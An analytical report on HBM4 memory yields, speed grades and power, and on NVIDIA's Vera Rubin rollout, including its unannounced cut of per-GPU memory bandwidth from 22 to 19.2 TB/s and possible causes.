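Reported yields have risen since 2025, although all the figures for finished stacks come from unnamed sources. In July 2026, *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026), in the Korean newspaper ETNews, put Samsung's HBM4 yield at about 70%. Samsung's 1c DRAM yield had passed 80% early in the year. In August, *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%* (Wang, 2026), in DIGITIMES, reported a further improvement.

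SK hynix told investors on 28 October that its HBM4 yields had exceeded the original plan, but it gave no number. On 6 November, *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다* (조, 2026), published by the Korean news site Newspim, reported a yield in the mid-60% range. Six days later, *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%* (杨, 2026) relayed a Chosun Biz report that the yield had passed 70%. The two figures probably differ more because of their sources than because of a sudden improvement. A rise from 60% to 70% gives SK hynix about 17% more stacks from the same production.

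Samsung's reported yield is higher than SK hynix's, which is surprising because Samsung's design is riskier. SK hynix's design may have less speed to spare, so more of its stacks miss the threshold. The companies may also count differently. In the invented example, the same factory could truthfully report a yield of 80%, 60% or 35%, depending on how it counted. Neither Samsung nor SK hynix has published the speed at which it counts a stack as good.

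### What the speed costs in power

Micron advertises more than 20% better power efficiency for HBM4 than for its own 12-high HBM3E at 9.2 Gbps. The figure comes from an internal power calculator, and Micron defines the workload only as "60/30/10/75". The first three numbers add up to 100, so they may be the percentages of reads, writes and idle time.

Micron does not specify whether the 20% refers to energy per bit or total power, but total power is very unlikely because Micron also claims 2.3 times the bandwidth of HBM3E. Moving that much data with 20% less power would take 65% less energy per bit, and Micron would surely have advertised the larger number. If each bit takes 20% less energy, a stack at full traffic draws 1.84 times as much power as an HBM3E stack (2.3 × 0.8). If efficiency means 20% more bandwidth per watt, it draws 1.92 times as much (2.3 / 1.2).

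Micron also has not said at what speed its HBM4 achieves the saving of over 20%, so the figure may not hold at 11 Gbps. Micron already gave that figure in June 2025, when it was a projection from simulations and the advertised bandwidth was just over 2.0 TB/s, and did not change it when the bandwidth rose to 2.8 TB/s.

Samsung and SK hynix each claim about 40% better efficiency than the previous generation. These claims are not directly comparable with Micron's because each company started from a different HBM3E product. Samsung's HBM4 stack at 11.7 Gbps has 2.4 times the bandwidth of its HBM3E at 9.6 Gbps. If the 40% applies at that speed, the HBM4 stack draws between 1.5 and 1.7 times as much power, depending on how Samsung defines efficiency.

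The extra heat must escape through a stack of limited height. According to SK hynix figures reported by Tom's Hardware, the thermal burden has risen to 2.2 times its earlier level over several HBM generations. The dies in a 16-high stack are only about 50 micrometres thick, so a larger proportion of the material is oxide, which conducts heat poorly. *HBM4 battle shifts to cooling as hybrid bonding slips* (Han, July 2026) cited industry sources who expected cooling to decide the competition for the next high-capacity stacks.

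### Speed grades and order shares

In September 2025, TrendForce suggested that NVIDIA might drop the upgrade or split it into grades. It expected Samsung to have the largest share of output capable of 10 Gbps and SK hynix to remain the biggest supplier overall.

Later reports broadly fit the idea of separate grades. The Asia Business Daily described two speed bins in February 2026, and Hankyung described two test tiers a month later. NVIDIA has not confirmed either account. The grades do not correspond neatly to suppliers, since Samsung reportedly passed both tests. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* describes a lower initial target of about 20 TB/s per GPU, which suggests that NVIDIA has partly scaled back the upgrade.

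Forecasts of order shares disagree, partly because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis, as summarised by SemiMedia, expected SK hynix to receive about 70% of first-year HBM4 orders for Rubin and Samsung about 30%. Hankyung's sources expected Samsung to lead in HBM4 for Vera Rubin, and SK hynix to supply over half of all the HBM NVIDIA buys in 2026, including HBM3E. TrendForce forecast shares of global HBM output, measured in bits: 50% for SK hynix, down from 59% in 2025, and 28% for Samsung, up from 20%. SK hynix could lead the overall market while Samsung leads in HBM4 for Rubin, but the SemiAnalysis and Hankyung forecasts for Rubin contradict each other.

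Sources disagree most about Micron's role. SemiAnalysis gave it no share of the first year's orders. Hankyung expected it to supply HBM4 for mid-tier products such as Rubin CPX. That cannot be right as stated, because NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX with GDDR7, a cheaper kind of memory. Ahmad and colleagues add that CPX has almost disappeared from NVIDIA's 2026 plans. TrendForce's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* (2026) reported that all three suppliers were in the final stage of qualification in February, and predicted that NVIDIA would use them all. In July, Han described a three-way contest to supply HBM4 for Vera Rubin. Given these reports and Micron's own announcement, Micron probably became a supplier, but later and with smaller volumes than the Korean companies.

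NVIDIA had good reason to keep all three suppliers, because no single one could meet all of Rubin's demand, as I-Connect007 reports from the same TrendForce release. Prices of ordinary DRAM had also risen sharply since late 2025. According to Hankyung, server memory modules cost about $1.3 per gigabit, close to the price of NVIDIA's best HBM3E, and Samsung might earn more from ordinary DRAM than from HBM4. The more HBM4 stacks a maker has to reject for speed, the more reason it has to favor ordinary DRAM, and NVIDIA may have to pay more or accept a slower grade to keep its supply.

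### The next request: 17 to 18 Gbps

NVIDIA has reportedly asked for an even larger increase in pin speed for the next generation, HBM4E. Samsung showed HBM4E at 16 Gbps and 4.0 TB/s per stack in March 2026 (Mujtaba, *Samsung Unveils HBM4E Memory*). SK hynix previewed a 12-high stack with up to 4 TB/s in June (Mujtaba, 2026, *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*). In November, *삼성전자 HBM4E, 핀당 17Gbps 구현…6개월 만에 최고속도 경신* (박, 2026), published by the Korean outlet iNews24, reported that Samsung was developing an 8-high version for 17 to 18 Gbps at NVIDIA's request. The account of this request, like that of the HBM4 request, comes from unnamed sources.

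An 8-high stack would make the speed easier to reach, because signals travel a shorter distance and fewer dies produce heat. But it would hold less data. Samsung plans 32 GB for its 8-high HBM4E, compared with 48 GB for the 12-high version and 36 GB for the HBM4 stacks in Rubin.

Samsung will present a 48 GB HBM4E stack at ISSCC on 16 February 2027. It runs at 17 Gbps per pin, which gives 4.35 TB/s across 2,048 pins. The official programme lists the paper, so it is firmer evidence than the reported request, but it covers a demonstrated speed, not volume production. It is unclear whether this stack is related to the 8-high product for NVIDIA.

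At that speed, each bit lasts only 59 picoseconds, compared with 91 at 11 Gbps. Jitter of 40 picoseconds would take up 68% of that time, up from 40% at 10 Gbps. Samsung's design therefore includes an eye monitor, a circuit that checks how clearly a receiver can tell ones from zeros. A second circuit detects brief drops in the supply voltage, which can make a signal arrive late. 박 reports that Samsung uses both circuits to check signals and power while the dies are still on the wafer. If Samsung finds a fault at this stage, it loses only one die instead of possibly losing a whole assembled stack.

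## Did the push delay Vera Rubin, and how fast is its memory in production?

Vera Rubin systems reached customers in the second half of 2026, as NVIDIA had promised, so the public schedule shows no delay from the push for faster pins. Each Rubin GPU has 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, or about 9.4 Gbps per pin, down from the 22 TB/s NVIDIA advertised in January.

### The delay to HBM4

In January 2026, TrendForce said volume production of HBM4 would begin no earlier than the end of the first quarter. It attributed this to the redesigns for speeds above 11 Gbps and to strong demand for Blackwell, which had led NVIDIA to move Rubin's production schedule. NVIDIA had raised its shipment targets for the B300 and GB300, the latest Blackwell products, and ordered more HBM3E for them. In February, TrendForce expected the HBM4 suppliers to complete qualification in the second quarter.

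TrendForce attributed the memory's delay to the higher specification and Rubin's delay to Blackwell's success. It added that Rubin's new schedule gave the memory makers more time to refine their parts. The redesign might have delayed Rubin if NVIDIA had kept the old schedule, but TrendForce did not say how much each cause contributed to Rubin's delay.

SK hynix says it began mass production in September 2025, and Samsung says it began in February 2026, both earlier than TrendForce's date. TrendForce could still be right, because a maker can start production at its own risk before a customer approves the parts. NVIDIA planned to start packaging Rubin in mid-2026, so even if the memory makers only started at the end of March, that left about three months.

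An older rumour did connect a Rubin delay to AMD. In August 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a Fubon Research note warning that NVIDIA was redesigning Rubin to counter AMD's MI450. NVIDIA had sent a first version of the chip to the factory in June, and Fubon expected a second to follow in late September or October, which would limit volumes in 2026. The note as relayed does not mention higher memory speed, though that could be one reason to revise a GPU. NVIDIA denied any delay.

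### From "in production" to delivered racks

NVIDIA has announced Rubin's production several times, and each announcement described a different stage. At CES in January 2026, Jensen Huang said the NVL72 was in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production*. ServeTheHome reported that the factories had delivered all the necessary chips by then, but that NVIDIA was still getting the first systems to work in its labs. Finished systems were due in the second half of the year.

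NVIDIA sent customers the first Vera Rubin samples in late February. Samples let customers test the system and prepare their software and data centres before production shipments begin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* quotes NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that production shipments remained on track for the second half of the year.

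Huang said at the Computex trade show in early June that Vera Rubin was in "full production" and named Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Oracle as early recipients, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*. The headline of GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* ends with "again". Full production here meant that server makers were building systems at scale, but deliveries were still to come.

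New rumours of a delay followed in July, which NVIDIA denied, as Mujtaba (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors*. The setback in question concerned Kyber, a future rack for 144 GPUs of the next model, Rubin Ultra. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* cites SemiAnalysis as saying that the large circuit board connecting Kyber's parts was hard to manufacture. That problem is unrelated to HBM4 and to the racks NVIDIA was about to ship.

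On 21 July, NVIDIA announced that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, was the first cloud company to get an NVL72 running and validate it. Peterson (2026), in *Nvidia Rubin Architecture*, a guide from a GPU rental company, dates volume shipments to August. But TecStudio, in a Brazilian report of 29 October titled *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), wrote that the NVL72 had started shipping to customers only the previous week. The first date may refer to NVIDIA's deliveries to its partners and the second to finished racks. By 27 October, NVIDIA listed the NVL72 as "Available Now".

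All of these dates fall within the half-year that Kress and Huang promised. NVIDIA may have missed an earlier internal target, and faster memory might have allowed it to build more systems sooner. In mid-November, Peterson still described Rubin as scarce at the four cloud companies that offered it. Strong demand or a slow start at the server makers could also explain the scarcity, so it is poor evidence of a memory problem.

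### The cut to 19.2 TB/s

In June 2026, the month of the "full production" announcement, NVIDIA published a datasheet that still listed 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth per GPU. The table compares the datasheet's figures with the revised ones. The revised figures for the GPU and the NVL72 come from NVIDIA's product page. Those for the HGX Rubin NVL8, the eight-GPU server platform, come from ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), which relays ServeTheHome's reporting.

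| | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | −12.7% |
| Equivalent pin speed, eight stacks | 10.7 Gbps | 9.4 Gbps | −12.7% |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s | −16.7% |
| Memory bandwidth per NVL72 | 1,580 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | −11.4% |
| Memory bandwidth per NVL8 | 176 TB/s | 130 TB/s | −26.1% |
| Memory capacity per NVL8 | 2.3 TB | 2 TB | −13% |

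NVLink is the connection GPUs use to exchange data. The NVL72's memory bandwidth seems to fall less than the single GPU's only because NVIDIA rounds the total for 72 GPUs at 19.2 TB/s from 1,382 TB/s to 1,400 TB/s. Each GPU still has 288 GB of memory, and the NVL72's bandwidth to the outside network rose by 12.5%.

NVIDIA changed the specifications without an announcement, and the date is slightly uncertain. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) places the edits in September. HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026), published on 26 October, refers to October documents, and TecStudio's article three days later puts the update in the previous week. October is better supported because HardverFokusz.hu and TecStudio published that month, while Nexithon Technologies published in mid-November.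 NVIDIA may also have edited different pages at different times.

NVIDIA probably expected the lower speed. In February, its *DGX Rubin NVL8* page listed 160 TB/s of memory bandwidth for a system with eight Rubin GPUs, or 20 TB/s each, although the company was advertising 22 TB/s elsewhere. A slide NVIDIA showed at the Hot Chips conference in August, reproduced by ServeTheHome, listed 800 PB/s for a 100-megawatt data centre. The computing power on the slide corresponds to about 40,000 GPUs, which again works out to 20 TB/s each, whereas 22 TB/s each would give 880 PB/s. The slide's figures are heavily rounded, so this calculation is only a hint.

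Accounts also differ on whether NVIDIA reduced Rubin's computing power. ServerNews reports no change, while TecStudio reports that training performance fell from 280 to 270 PFLOPS (quadrillion operations per second) with 4-bit numbers and from 140 to 130 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers. Both can be right, because the cut seems to affect only the NVL8, whose June specification matches TecStudio's starting figures. The product page still lists 35 and 17.5 PFLOPS per GPU for 4-bit and 8-bit training, the same as in June, and the NVL72's figures are also unchanged.

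### NVIDIA's explanation

An NVIDIA representative responded to the criticism in a statement to Wccftech, which TecStudio relayed in Portuguese. According to the statement, the earlier specifications were preliminary targets from development, and the new ones reflect what the system sustains in qualified volume production. Independent benchmarks had already used the production specifications, so their results needed no correction.

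The first claim fits the June datasheet, which labels its figures "preliminary" and "subject to change". But buyers had reason to take the figures seriously, since NVIDIA had just said the product was in full production. If the claim about benchmarks is also true, production systems ran at the lower speed for months while NVIDIA's public documents listed 22 TB/s. The statement does not specify which part of the system failed to sustain the original speed.

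### What limited the speed?

Every explanation for the lower speed is an inference. The most obvious is memory yield, and Chu and colleagues had already expected only about 20 TB/s from the first shipments because of the suppliers' difficulties. But all three suppliers advertise more than 11 Gbps, and even the slower of the two test tiers reported in March was 10 Gbps, enough for 20.5 TB/s.

Slow memory can still explain a bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s if NVIDIA wanted some margin. A stack that passes at 10 Gbps has about 7 picoseconds to spare on each bit when it runs at 9.4 Gbps. NVIDIA could then build GPUs from both the 10 Gbps and 11 Gbps grades and run both at the same speed.

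A shortage of memory would give NVIDIA the same incentive, because a lower speed lets it use more of the suppliers' output. Price matters too. *NVIDIA Trims Vera Rubin Memory* (Zafar, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that HBM4 could cost $53 per gigabyte by 2027. At that price, the 20.7 TB in one NVL72 would cost about $1.1 million, or 12% of Bernstein's $9.1 million valuation of the rack.

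Other products show signs of a shortage. In the same revision, NVIDIA changed the Vera CPU's memory from 1.5 TB to "up to" 1.5 TB. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes versions of the next GPU with as little as 192 GB. But these changes concern capacity, and slower pins don't reduce how many gigabytes NVIDIA has to buy. Accepting slower pins helps NVIDIA only if slower stacks are cheaper or easier to get.

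Power and heat are also possible causes. At Yogananda and Li's figure of 0.9 picojoules per bit, the interface of one stack uses about 19.8 W at 10.7 Gbps and 17.3 W at 9.4 Gbps. Running a GPU's eight stacks at the lower speed would save about 20 W, slightly more than 1% of the 1,800 W per GPU that NVIDIA assumes in the June datasheet for a four-GPU system. The DRAM dies would also use less power. If the power of a whole stack rose in proportion to speed from Ma and Patterson's figure of 40 W at 6.4 Gbps, the saving would be closer to 70 W per GPU.

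Memory temperature may matter more than the cost of electricity. NVIDIA designed the NVL72 for cooling water that enters at 45 °C, only 40 degrees below the temperature at which DRAM must refresh twice as often in Yogananda and Li's model. Under their assumptions for a stack of 16 memory dies, the slower interface alone cools the hottest die by about 3 °C. Rubin's stacks have 12, so the real effect could differ.

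Slow memory cannot explain the cut to NVLink bandwidth, because NVLink traffic does not pass through the HBM stacks. Olšan, in *Ostuda krále umělé inteligence?*, therefore suspects a problem in the Rubin GPU itself. The NVL8 and NVL72 both lost a sixth of their NVLink bandwidth although they are built differently, so the cause is more likely something they share, such as the GPU or the NVLink switch chip, than the wiring of one rack.

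A single faulty circuit is less likely. SemiAnalysis describes Rubin as two large processor dies with separate, smaller dies for input and output. If the NVLink circuits are on the smaller dies and the memory PHY is on the large ones, a common cause would have to be broader, such as the power budget or the electrical quality of the package. Or NVIDIA may have had two unrelated problems and corrected both figures in one update.

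If the memory alone explains the speed, NVIDIA most plausibly chose one at which it could use most of the qualified stacks with a safe margin. This fits SemiAnalysis's early forecast, the two reported grades and the scarcity of HBM4. A limit on the GPU's side of the link remains a serious alternative explanation. In the interposer study described in Signal Integrity Journal, the link needed extra receiver circuits to go beyond 9.8 Gbps, which is just above Rubin's new speed.

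### Does the NVL8 have seven stacks per GPU?

The NVL8's memory bandwidth fell by twice the percentage that the single GPU's did, and its capacity also fell. Slower pins cannot reduce capacity, so NVIDIA must have reduced the amount of usable memory as well. Seven active stacks per GPU would explain both reductions.

| Memory in each of the eight GPUs | Capacity per NVL8 | Bandwidth per NVL8 |
|---|---|---|
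| Eight 36 GB stacks at 9.4 Gbps | 2.30 TB | 154 TB/s |
| Seven 36 GB stacks at 9.4 Gbps | 2.02 TB | 134 TB/s |
| Eight 32 GB stacks at 8 Gbps | 2.05 TB | 131 TB/s |
| Reported specification | 2 TB | 130 TB/s |

The seven-stack result of 134 TB/s becomes 130 if NVIDIA rounds to two significant figures, as it did for the NVL72. Eight smaller stacks at the JEDEC baseline would fit that figure equally well. But that would require a different memory product for one system, while seven stacks would let NVIDIA use the same parts everywhere and sell GPUs in which one stack or one memory interface does not work.

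The reduced computing power supports the idea that the NVL8 gets lower-grade GPUs. In June, its 8-bit figure was exactly half its 4-bit figure. If that ratio still holds, and NVIDIA rounded the new values of 270 and 130 PFLOPS to the nearest ten, the true 4-bit figure is between 265 and 270 PFLOPS, a cut of 4 to 5%. A missing memory stack would not slow the arithmetic units, so NVIDIA would have to be running them at a lower clock speed or using fewer of them. NVIDIA has not confirmed any of this.

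In the June datasheet, NVIDIA advertised three times the memory bandwidth of the HGX B200, the Blackwell system with eight GPUs, for the NVL8. Each Blackwell GPU has 8 TB/s, so the actual ratio was 2.75 then and is 2.0 now. The NVL8 also has slightly less memory than the newer HGX B300, which NVIDIA lists at 2.1 TB.

### What the lower speed costs in practice

The example of a single user and a model with 200 GB of weights shows the effect on text generation.

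| Bandwidth per GPU | Time to read 200 GB | Limit for one user |
|---|---|---|
| 22 TB/s, advertised | 9.1 ms | 110 tokens per second |
| 19.2 TB/s, in production | 10.4 ms | 96 tokens per second |
| 16.4 TB/s, eight stacks at 8 Gbps | 12.2 ms | 82 tokens per second |
| 16.25 TB/s, NVL8 | 12.3 ms | 81 tokens per second |

The cut therefore lowers the limit by about 13%. With a fixed delay of 3 milliseconds per step, the loss shrinks to 10%. The cut hardly affects prefill. The NVL8's GPUs have about the same bandwidth as they would with eight stacks at the JEDEC baseline.

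Rubin's memory bandwidth is also 2% below the 19.6 TB/s that AMD announced for the MI455X, whereas its earlier specification was 12% above that figure. The 2% gap is unlikely to decide which GPU is faster in use, but it removes the bandwidth advantage that NVIDIA had apparently sought. The slower NVLink also hurts the performance of models spread over many GPUs, since any transfer that uses the full link now takes 20% longer.

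Measured results are much better than these figures might suggest. According to NVIDIA, CoreWeave ran the open model DeepSeek-R1 on a Vera Rubin NVL72 in July and got ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as on the Grace Blackwell NVL72. The Next Web points out that this figure came from NVIDIA's own briefing, not an independent test. In its October statement, NVIDIA claimed 30 times the performance per watt of the GB300 NVL72 in AI agent benchmarks and referred customers to tests run with SemiAnalysis and Artificial Analysis.

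Rubin's memory bandwidth is only 2.4 times Blackwell's 8 TB/s, so most of a tenfold gain must come from elsewhere. Rubin has more computing power, and its design also reduces some delays that faster memory cannot remove. SemiAnalysis' *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference* gives an example from mixture-of-experts models, whose experts are stored at different memory addresses. A Blackwell GPU has to update a record in memory and wait each time it switches experts. Rubin passes the new address along with the instruction that fetches the data, which speeds up decode for small batches.

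NVIDIA did not change its performance claims when it changed the specification. The June datasheet and the revised product page both list up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 NVL72. NVIDIA may have based that figure on the slower memory from the start, or "up to 10x" may be loose enough to cover both speeds. These claims all compare Rubin with Blackwell, so measuring the performance lost to slower memory would require testing the same Rubin GPU at both speeds.
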